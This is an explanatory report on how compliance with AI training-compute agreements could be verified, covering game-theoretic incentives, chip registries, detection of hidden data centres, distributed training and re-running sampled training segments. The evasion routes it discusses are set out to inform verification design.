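# Verifying compliance with AI training agreements when parties hold private information

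## What the parties agree to and what each cannot see

In a training agreement, two or more AI developers or states (the parties) commit to limit, pause or declare large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. A verifier, which may be a rival party, an auditor or an international body, collects and judges the evidence that the parties are complying. Verification is difficult mainly because the parties hold private information. Each knows its own models, machines and plans far better than the others do, and often has commercial or military reasons to keep them secret.

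As of early December 2026, no training agreement with mutual verification appears to be in force. Six US companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September. The four commitments listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* cover internal controls and outside assessment but do not limit training. The signers have until the end of the year to hire their auditors, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The US and China have a dialogue on AI, which Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi also have a spoken understanding about human involvement in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after their talks.

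### Training runs and the case for limiting compute

The AI model behind a chatbot is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that produces those weights or substantially improves them. In the first stage, pretraining, a program has the model predict text, measures the errors, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant by rewarding good answers. The arithmetic runs on AI chips, which do many multiplications at once, and developers link tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres. This processing power is usually called compute.

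The size of a run has a unit, the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. A limit can refer to this total or to processing speed in FLOP per second, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out, and the two are easy to confuse. A simple product connects them:

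total FLOP = number of chips × useful FLOP per second from each chip × seconds of running

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second at 40% of its nominal speed. At that rate, a developer needs about 290,000 chips to reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or about 79,000 to reach it in a year. A limit on total operations therefore doesn't determine how many chips a developer uses, because one with fewer chips can train for longer. But a company with far fewer than 79,000 such chips could not complete a run of that size within a year.

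The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists five properties that make compute suitable to limit, even though the underlying worry is what the models can do. Frontier training requires compute, and the amount it uses has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters take up buildings and power, which gives outsiders something to detect. A government can withhold chips, whereas anyone who gets hold of an algorithm or a dataset can copy it. Compute is also countable. Finally, chip production is concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

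These are good reasons for thinking that a compute limit is checkable, but weaker reasons for thinking that it limits the right thing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe), but uses pretraining compute as a proxy because the science is too undeveloped for that. The proxy also becomes less accurate over time, because better methods get the same capability from fewer operations. Koopmanschap and Barten base their whole analysis on the possibility that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities will fall, which would put a violation within reach of more actors. A cap may remain useful for a year without changes, but over ten years it would have to be lowered repeatedly.

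### Terms and breaches

Most proposals contain one or more of four kinds of term. A verifier can only look for facts, so it helps to ask what fact would count as a breach of each kind.

| Term | What the parties promise | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | No training run above a stated total | The operations spent on one run pass the total |
| Pause | No training of a stated kind for a stated period | Such a run is under way on a party's chips during the period |
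| Advance declaration | Notice to a verifier before any large run | A large run begins without notice, or departs from the notice |
| Limit on the rate of progress | A waiting period between models, a ceiling on research compute, or a capability level not to pass before a set date | A party uses a new model too early, exceeds the ceiling, or has a model that passes the level before the date |

A training run breaches a compute cap only when its total compute passes the limit, which happens late. In its first week, a run that will stop at 5 × 10^26 FLOP can look exactly like one that will continue to 2 × 10^27. Until the total passes the cap, a verifier can judge only from the developer's stated plan and the size of the cluster.

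Under a pause, the parties don't have to wait for a running total, but they still have to specify which computations it covers, because the same chips also serve customers. A pause is also the most politically demanding agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has ranked possible international agreements from most to least feasible: a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, testing before release, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a full pause.

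Under the advance declaration system that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and firms that rent out chips check the notice before giving the developer access to a large cluster. Declaration does not restrict training by itself, but it helps a verifier because any undeclared large run is a breach, whatever its purpose or final size.

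Limits on the rate of progress were the most popular idea of 2026, but they are the hardest to tie to a fact that can be checked. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) distinguishes "pacing" from halting: training continues, but companies take adequate time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei has since proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors, except in safety work, and that he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps but has not proposed values for them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would restrict the share of compute used to make models more capable, which drops from 66% to 20% in its illustration. Companies would log every workload and publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, for an auditor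 to check. Dean and Larsen concede that they cannot precisely define the work they want to restrict.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but noted that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. A company could therefore comply with a loss limit and keep improving its model in that stage. In general, the closer a term comes to what people fear, the more the verifier seems to have to rely on interpretation rather than counting.

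### Three companies and one cap

The rest of this report uses one hypothetical example. Companies A, B and C agree that for a year none of them will start a training run above 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the 2024 figure from Wasil and colleagues. The total includes every stage of a run, including reinforcement learning, so a company cannot reset the count by pausing partway through. All three own large numbers of chips and use most of them to serve customers, which the agreement allows. Some of those chips are declared compute, meaning the company has reported them to the verifier. Part of the verifier's job is to find out whether the companies have chips they haven't reported.

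What A cannot see about B falls under three heads.

B's capabilities are how good its models and methods are. Suppose B has a technique that achieves with 5 × 10^26 FLOP what A needs 10^27 to achieve. B breaks no rule by using it, but A would want to know, because the cap then constrains A more than B. The remedy is for an evaluator to test B's models and report the results without revealing the methods. Companies resist even this. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that AI companies which promised outside evaluators the same access as employees have given them less, because even a company with nothing shameful to hide has intellectual property to protect.

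B's actions are what it is running. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks shows why these are hard to verify. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company can check the delay, since no outsider saw the original start date or will see the run begin. This is true whether or not the post is right to suspect the motive. The question is what Anthropic's chips did in November and December, so records of chip activity that the company could not rewrite would answer it, but better tests of its finished models would not. The remedy for hidden actions is therefore monitoring, backed by some penalty when the records show a breach.

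B's intentions are what it would do with a lead, or in some other situation that has not yet come up. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. In thezvi's reading, the essay does not explain why the company would notice in time and then stop. No inspector can settle this, because the promise is about a future choice, and the people who will face it quite possibly do not know how they would choose. Others can change the incentives so that keeping the promise is in the company's interest when the time comes, or look for conduct now that a company would not find worthwhile unless it meant the promise.

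Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. Perfect monitoring of B's chips would tell A little about B's methods. Eleven months of records with no violations would not show A whether B believes in the agreement or is complying only until its new data centre is ready.

### Games with hidden types

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its best-known model, the prisoner's dilemma, fits the basic worry about training agreements. Leaving C aside for now, A and B each decide whether to keep the cap or break it. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

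| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. Breaking the cap alone (5) beats joint restraint (3), which beats a race (1), which beats being the only one to hold back (0). A does better by breaking the cap whether B keeps it (5 against 3) or breaks it (1 against 0). The same holds for B, so both break it and each gets 1 when they could have had 3. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies described this sort of pressure in a joint statement in July 2026. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their point as every company and every country having reason not to slow down on its own.

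That pressure does not prove that the payoffs have this order, though. Some companies may prefer joint restraint to a solitary lead, and their rivals cannot tell which ones. Game theorists model this uncertainty with types. A party's type is its private characteristics, and the other parties assign probabilities to the types it might be.

Suppose there are two types. A racing company has the payoffs in the table. A cautious company values a lead over a compliant rival at only 2, below the 3 it gets from joint restraint, and is otherwise the same. Each company knows its own type and believes that the other is cautious with probability p. A Bayesian equilibrium is a set of plans, one for every type of every party, such that no type expects to gain by switching, given its beliefs and the others' plans. Racing companies break the cap in any equilibrium of this game. A cautious company that expects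 cautious rivals to keep the cap and racing rivals to break it can work out its two options:

- keeping the cap gives 3p, since it gets 3 from a cautious rival and 0 from a racing one;
- breaking the cap gives 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p.

Keeping the cap is better than breaking it when p is above one half. At p = 0.7, keeping yields 2.1 and breaking yields 1.7. At p = 0.4, keeping yields 1.2 and breaking yields 1.4, so A and B may both be cautious and prefer joint restraint to any other outcome, yet both break the cap because neither can tell that the other is cautious. A high p does not guarantee compliance either, because there is always a second equilibrium in which everybody breaks the cap because they expect everybody else to. The third company makes compliance harder. If a single breach is enough to spoil the arrangement, A keeps the cap only if the probability that B and C are both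 cautious is above one half. If each is cautious with an independent probability of 0.7, that probability is 0.49.

A signal is any observation whose probability depends on what a party is or does. A signal that raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 can save the agreement without any threat of punishment. It will not be enough with racing companies, because they break the cap whatever they believe, so their payoffs have to change.

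Repeating the game can make restraint worthwhile, because a breach then has consequences beyond the round in which it happens. Suppose two racing companies play the game in the first table every month with no fixed end, and each keeps the cap until the other breaks it, then breaks it every month afterwards. Let d be the weight a company gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − d). A breach is worth 5 now and 1 in every later month, for a total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good whenever d is one half or more, so a company that cares about next month at least two-thirds as much as this one does clearly better by keeping the cap.

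The calculation overstates how well real agreements would hold. It assumes that each company sees a breach as soon as the month ends. It also assumes that the agreement has no last month, but A, B and C have agreed on twelve. In the twelfth, a racing company has no later month to protect, so it breaks the cap. Its rivals foresee this in the eleventh, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month unless the companies expect to renew. Finally, the calculation assumes that the injured party can still respond. If a secret run could win a decisive lead before the others reacted, which arms-control writers call breakout, the company considering it would be playing a single round.

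## Finding and counting AI chips

How quickly a rival would notice a breach depends first on whether the verifier knows which chips each company has. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that even good checks on monitored chips cannot rule out training in a secret data centre.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three parts, according to how a chip could come to take part in a forbidden run.

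- Escape from control: a chip in a monitored facility does forbidden work. The verifier succeeds if no monitored facility breaks the agreement.
- Uncontrolled acquisition: a newly made chip goes to a facility that nobody monitors. The verifier succeeds if every new chip that could contribute to a breach ends up in a monitored facility.
- Hidden capacity: a party already has chips that it has not declared. The verifier succeeds if no undeclared stock large enough for a forbidden run stays unknown.

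They then sorted the measures in eight published proposals under these headings. Seven provide for on-site inspectors, and seven for a registry of chip locations. Only six include satellite surveillance to find hidden chips, and the other two, by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, have no method of detecting them. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as agreements extend to smaller training runs, because the other two parts of verification deal with chips and factories that the verifier already knows about.

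### Declarations, sales records and chip counts

Each company first declares its sites and the number and type of AI chips at each. The verifier needs no access for this and learns only what the company chooses to report. But the declaration commits the company to figures that later evidence can contradict.

The verifier then compares the declaration with the records of the firms that make and sell the chips. There are few of these firms. The processors come mostly from TSMC, the fast memory that AI chips need from three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and the machines that print the finest circuits from ASML alone. A verifier with access to production and sales records could work out roughly how many chips exist and who first bought them. For each company, the comparison is a subtraction:

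unexplained chips = chips delivered − chips resold or scrapped − chips declared

Suppose the makers' records show that company B received 640,000 H100-class chips. B documents the sale or scrapping of 20,000 and declares 580,000, which leaves 40,000 unexplained. Running for a whole year, those 40,000 chips could do about 5 × 10^26 useful operations, or half the cap of 10^27. The verifier can therefore leave some chips unexplained, as long as their number stays well below the 79,000 that could reach the cap in a year, which is about an eighth of the 620,000 B should have. If the cap were 10^25 FLOP, the tolerance would be 790 chips, or roughly one in 800, and ordinary bookkeeping errors might exceed that. Both tolerances also assume that checks inside the declared sites prevent B from secretly using declared chips together with hidden ones.

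Public data are far less precise than this. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could complete twelve training runs of 10^27 FLOP each in a year. The unaccounted-for chips probably belong to many owners, so the million is better read as an upper bound on the largest hidden cluster than as evidence that one exists.

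A verifier with legal access to private records should do better than this. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, notes in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that AI chips are expensive capital goods and leave records when a firm buys, sells or writes them off against tax. A business that hides a purchase from the tax authorities gives up a large deduction. Customs data can reveal a surge of chip imports into a region whose declared sites do not need them. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks the buyers of exported defence equipment before and after shipment. Paper records are weakest for old chips, chips that never cross a border and chips bought through shell companies.

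Site inspections check whether declared chips are actually present. Inspectors visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to detect anyone moving chips out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that inspections could start immediately because they need no new technology, but the host has to let inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a declared data centre could contain a hidden room with undeclared chips, so inspectors can also compare the building's plans with its interior. Counting chips at declared sites gives no direct evidence about chips elsewhere in the country.

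Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. With several servers, the verifier can narrow down the chip's location without entering the building. However, anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer in the chip's place, and many chips already in use lack the firmware to take part.

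### The search for undeclared sites

*Mechanisms to Verify* recommends relying mainly on the chip count, because secret data centres may be hard to find and several can work together as one. A search is still necessary when the count leaves many chips unaccounted for. Wasil and colleagues group ten verification methods by the access they require. A state can use five of them alone, three need the consent of the suspected party, and two need chip makers to build new functions into their products. The table covers the methods that can help find an undeclared site, drawing on both their account and Koopmanschap and Barten's.

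| Evidence | What it shows | What access it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Construction, cooling equipment and escaping heat | None | Small sites, underground sites, and sites that release heat into water |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features in finer detail | Permission to fly over | Anything inside an ordinary-looking building |
| Electricity data | A heavy load that stays flat day and night | The utility's cooperation, or espionage | Sites with their own generators, or that resemble other heavy users |
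| Customs and bank records | Unusual imports and purchases | Cooperation from customs offices and banks | Local production, old stock and front companies |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Where a site is and what it is for | A safe way for staff to talk | Small, closed teams |
| Vibration and noise sensors | Machinery, including underground | A position close to the site | Sites with good damping, or that nobody suspects |
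| Short-notice inspections | What a building contains | Consent, usually given in advance by treaty | Sites that nobody suspects |

People can tell a verifier what a building is for, which instruments cannot detect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties their information brings in. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers shared $83 million after exposing misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch. A company or state that expects tip-offs can stop its staff from contacting a verifier, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews, which do not rely on an employee making contact first. For A, B and C, whose engineers move between employers and know one another, information from staff may be the cheapest evidence available.

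### How detectability falls with scale

The size of a site largely determines whether anyone can find it from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s continuously draw about 10 megawatts (MW), or 1 kilowatt each. At that rate, a 10^27 FLOP run draws about 290 MW if it lasts 100 days and 79 MW if it lasts a year. For a threshold 100 times lower, the power draw over each period is also 100 times lower. The table includes the four of the eight proposals that specify a ban.

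| Ban on runs above | Who proposes it | Chips and power for a 100-day run | Chips and power for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 290,000; 290 MW | 79,000; 79 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900; 2.9 MW | 790; 0.8 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 290; 0.3 MW | 79; 0.08 MW |

Three of the four also regulate smaller runs. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for runs of 10^25 FLOP or more, as would Aguirre, and Scher and colleagues would monitor runs of 10^22 FLOP or more.

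Satellite analysis works well for data centres down to about 10 MW. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in the available sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW.

The drop is due to cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it must remove 10 MW of heat, which takes cooling towers or large chiller plants. These look out of place on such a small building, since only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

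Electricity data also become less useful as loads get smaller. Even B's hypothetical 290 MW run would not stand out on power data alone, since some of the 137 cryptocurrency mines identified by US officials have capacities of up to 500 MW. A steady 10 MW load could come from any of an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, or from a smelter, a paper mill or a large hospital. The United States alone has millions of customers with loads comparable to 100 kW.

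Combining detection methods helps if they fail for different reasons. As a hypothetical example, if satellite images had a 60% chance of revealing a site and power data had an independent 50% chance, a verifier using both would miss the site only 20% of the time. That independence is doubtful when someone is deliberately hiding the site, because an underground site with its own generator could evade both methods.

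Clymer's result is difficult to use as a detection probability because it measures how often an observer recognises a data centre that nobody is trying to hide. For deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten give only a range: hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but a verifier could not rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. They add that the 10 MW limit rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They do not estimate how many months a search would take. A verifier could start searching before the training run, during deliveries and construction, but the extra time doesn't help much if the owner converts an existing building.

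### Training spread over many small sites

All the figures above are for runs at a single site. Developers prefer this arrangement because chips training the same model normally exchange corrections after every step, over links of 400 gigabits per second or more. Newer methods need far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps and sends a compressed summary of the changes, and the network then averages the changes from all the sites. Rahman (2026) estimates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that this could work over 100 megabits per second, a speed available to many households. Ignoring any loss of efficiency, the 79,000 chips of a year-long 10^27 run could be split among eight sites near the limit of what satellites can detect, or among about 5,000 sites of 16 chips each.

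In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, drafted an agreement that would require owners to register any cluster larger than sixteen H100s. A coalition led by the US and China would then monitor the registered clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $400,000 at the price Rahman uses, so the rule would reach many university laboratories and small firms. The draft already treated chips in different places as one cluster if they were networked to work together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this was hard to enforce, because if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

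Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much training a well-funded developer could do in up to two years using only sites below the threshold. The hardware for a 10^25 run would cost about $31 million, and for a 10^26 run about $3.8 billion, spread over thousands of sites. These runs would also produce worse models than their compute suggests. The copies of the model at different sites diverge between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the training. A small site can also hold only a small model, which has to train on far more data than is efficient. In the simulation, the 10^26 run yields a model that a well-planned run at a single site could match with about 2 × 10^25.

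These numbers are extrapolations. The largest published run using such methods took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The simulator's efficiency losses come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, which Rahman extrapolates by a factor of up to 250. He considers it well established that distributed training can pass the thresholds in existing laws and proposals, but calls the exact values above 10^26 FLOP substantially uncertain, and the cap in the example is ten times higher than that. For A, B and C, a few medium-sized hidden sites therefore seem more worrying than thousands of tiny ones, but the tiny sites would matter a great deal under a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP.

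MIRI's remedy is to count fast memory as well as computing capacity, so that a cluster would need registration if it exceeded 16 H100s on either measure (1,280 gigabytes for memory). An evader would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. MIRI's summary in April 2026 claimed that the change nearly doubles the cost of evasion, but Rahman's full paper a month later put the increase at roughly 50% for a 10^25 run. The extra sites may matter more than the money, because each one needs people to install and maintain the hardware, and any of them might reveal it.

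Rahman rates whistleblower programmes and a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private evaders. Against states, whistleblower programmes rate low and the registry medium. Monitoring internet traffic rates very low against both groups. MIRI concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such a network secret. It does not quantify this judgement, which assumes that the parties locate a very large share of existing chips on the first day.

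Others are less confident. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that further lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters would make tracking harder and more intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a more basic objection from the scholar Mueller, that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require control over computing infrastructure in general. It concludes that frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. Rahman's results partly support Mueller's objection at low thresholds, but at high thresholds the cost and the number of people involved still leave plenty of evidence for a verifier to find.

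### Stopping the supply of training chips

A registry is easier to maintain if the stock of chips stops growing. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Inference means running a finished model to answer questions, and it uses only some of the operations that training needs. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that one way to restrict a chip is to build an approved model's weights permanently into its circuits. Older chips would gradually go out of service. The pause might last ten years, and people could keep using existing models during it.

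The proposal relies on the same narrow supply chain as the chip registry. Shipping one of ASML's most advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and the machines' mirrors come from one German firm, Zeiss. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that a halt would require monitoring only a few key suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that a secret factory could not produce frontier AI chips today. They also point out the main benefit for a verifier, which is that if no new chips can escape monitoring, the search for hidden capacity has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins.

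The census of existing chips still has to succeed once. Eichengreen and colleagues concede, in the English version of their essay in Mint, that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census. Until the older chips are gone, inspectors would also need to confirm that nobody is training on them, and Fithian told Nautilus that the tools for this are still in development. He is reassured by how large a worthwhile violation would have to be. He estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. At the H100 rate, 100,000 chips would do 4 to 6 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the cap in the example is close to the size of a current frontier run, and breaching it would be a very large undertaking.

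A, B and C could not arrange a hardwired pause by themselves, because it needs the cooperation of the governments that control the suppliers. Their own agreement lets them keep buying chips, so the verifier has to repeat the subtraction with every delivery.

### Better methods and smaller runs

Progress in training methods, which gradually makes a compute cap a poorer proxy for capability, also makes counting harder every year. For present conditions, Rahman uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that pretraining becomes three times as efficient each year. For a world in which a treaty restricts AI research, he assumes a factor of 1.5. If a run needs 290,000 chips today, then after t years an equally capable one needs

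290,000 ÷ 3^t chips at the faster rate, or 290,000 ÷ 1.5^t at the slower one.

At the faster rate, the run needs only 10,000 chips, the approximate limit of satellite detection, after about three years, and 2,900 after just over four. At the slower rate, reaching these numbers takes about eight and eleven years. Better chips shorten both periods because the same computation then fits into a smaller building.

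Eichengreen and colleagues say that a hardwired pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. After ten years at the slower rate, today's 290,000-chip run would need about 5,000 chips and 5 MW, which is below what satellites can reliably detect. At the faster rate, the formula gives five chips. Ten years is too long an extrapolation to take literally, but a pause that left research on training methods unrestricted would probably stop being verifiable long before then.

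## Checking what declared chips were used for

Suppose the verifier has counted and located all 580,000 of B's declared chips. B says that some of them did a training run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which the cap allows, and that most of the others only served customers. The verifier has to check whether the chips did this work as B describes it and whether they did anything B left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a party trying to avoid detection would attack the weakest check, so a strong check on one of these questions does not make up for a weak check on the other.

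### Re-running random samples

Each step of a training run starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a verifier can check any part of the run without repeating the rest.

1. B divides the run into segments. It saves the weights at the start and end of each segment, along with the data and code it used in between.
2. During the run, B sends the verifier a cryptographic hash of each saved record. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so B can't swap the record later, and the hash does not reveal the weights.
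3. Once B has committed to its records, the verifier picks segments at random.
4. B loads the records for those segments onto a computer that both sides trust. The verifier confirms that they match the hashes and re-runs the segments.
5. The verifier compares the resulting weights with the ones B recorded.

If a fraction p of the segments is false, the probability that n random segments include at least one false one is

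1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the recorded training segments are false, a verifier who checks 300 at random has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, that chance falls to 26%, and the verifier must check about 3,000 segments to raise it to 95%. Random sampling can therefore easily miss a small number of false records. The verifier can partly compensate by also checking segments that look odd, such as those where the weights change unusually fast.

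The formula does not depend on how many segments the run has, so using shorter segments reduces the compute needed for the check. If B divides its run into 10,000 segments, re-running 300 of them takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would occupy about 17,000 H100s for a month. With a million segments, re-running 300 would occupy only about 170 H100s for a month. But B would then have to save its full weights every nine seconds during a 100-day run, so the two sides would probably agree on a number in between.

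In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which a developer keeps intermediate weights as evidence that it trained a model. In 2023, Shavit proposed using it to check compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally record the weights held in their memory, and their owner would have to show inspectors a training history that leads to those weights. The same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which tests whether the declared data produced the model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that proof-of-training-data needs further research before anyone can rely on it.

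### Getting the same result twice

Comparing the weights is difficult because even an honest re-run usually gives slightly different ones. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. AI chips split long sums among many parallel threads, and *Verde* (2025) explains that differences in chip design, such as the number of cores, can change the order in which a chip adds the partial sums.

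A verifier who replays part of a training run can accept any result within a tolerance of the recorded one, but this leaves room for cheating. The alternative is to make the arithmetic identical on every machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPEN-1B* for a complete pretraining run of a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their software fixes the order of every sum, the order of the training data and the random numbers. It also hashes the state of the model after every step. Anyone can replay a step on ordinary hardware, including a laptop, and an honest record has to match to the last bit.

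One argument that exact matching is necessary is that proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data give only probabilistic assurance, and could miss a few harmful examples slipped into the data. This is a serious weakness if the concern is a hidden backdoor in the model, but it matters much less for a compute cap, because a few extra examples add almost nothing to the total compute.

The run took 28 days on 48 H100s. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that exactness made it use about five times as much chip time as optimised conventional training. To finish its run in 100 days at that ratio, B would need about 870,000 chips instead of 174,000, which is more than it owns. The reported figures come from Gensyn, which developed the software and employs all the authors. The run was also small, at roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or about a 250,000th of the cap.

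The overhead may already be falling. *CertiSum* (2026) describes a method that produces identical training states on AMD and Nvidia chips, even when the developer changes how the work is divided among them. It often runs faster than ordinary training with 16-bit numbers. Some of that speed presumably comes from using 4-bit numbers, so the comparison does not show that producing identical states adds no overhead, but it suggests that the fivefold overhead comes from one particular design rather than a fundamental limit.

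Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a re-run. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a particular computation produced a particular result without revealing the inputs. B could prove that its weights came from the program and data it had committed to, without the data or weights having to leave its building. However, generating a proof takes far more computation than the training itself, which makes this impractical for large runs at present. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adds that proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation. It also cites work showing that a "hollow" model can pass zero-knowledge proofs of inference using little computation, so a valid proof may not mean that a full-sized model ran the inference.

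### Checking work for customers

The verifier can similarly test the claim that chips only served customers. B commits to a log of prompts, answers and random seeds, and the verifier re-runs a random sample through the declared model. This takes less chip time than the original work because the verifier can feed in the prompt and finished answer together, whereas the model had to generate the answer one token at a time.

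*DiFR* (2025) treats the comparison as a statistical test of whether any differences come from harmless rounding or from the provider using a different model, number format or settings. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier can reproduce inference on Nvidia chips exactly without slowing down the service. The provider has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and how many requests it processed together at each step. The method fails if the software uses certain functions that let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

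The clearest published error rates come from work on a different problem, stopping an intruder from smuggling a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in its answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes re-checking answers on a separate trusted server. For one model with 30 billion weights, this cut the information an intruder could smuggle out to less than 0.5%, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Stealing a large model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The low false-positive rate is encouraging for treaty verification too, although a million checks of honest work would still produce about 100 false flags.

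### Balancing the books

If B uses some of its chips for work that it never logs, every sample the verifier takes from the log can still pass. The verifier therefore also needs compute accounting, which compares the recorded work with the work the chips could have done. In this hypothetical example, B's declared chips run for 100 days at the H100 rate.

| What B says the chips did | Number of chips |
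|---|---|
| Declared run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP | 174,000 |
| Served customers | 300,000 |
| Stood idle or under repair | 46,000 |
| No record | 60,000 |
| Total declared | 580,000 |

The 60,000 chips with no record could supply about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or 7.6 × 10^26 in a year. Neither amount exceeds the cap by itself. But B could use these chips to continue training the declared model, which would bring that model's total to almost 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP after a year.

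The missing work adds to any gap in the chip count. In the earlier example, the sales records left 40,000 of B's chips unexplained, too few for a run of 10^27 FLOP within a year. Adding the 60,000 here gives 100,000 chips, which could do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. A verifier that sets separate tolerances for missing chips and missing work has to consider the two together.

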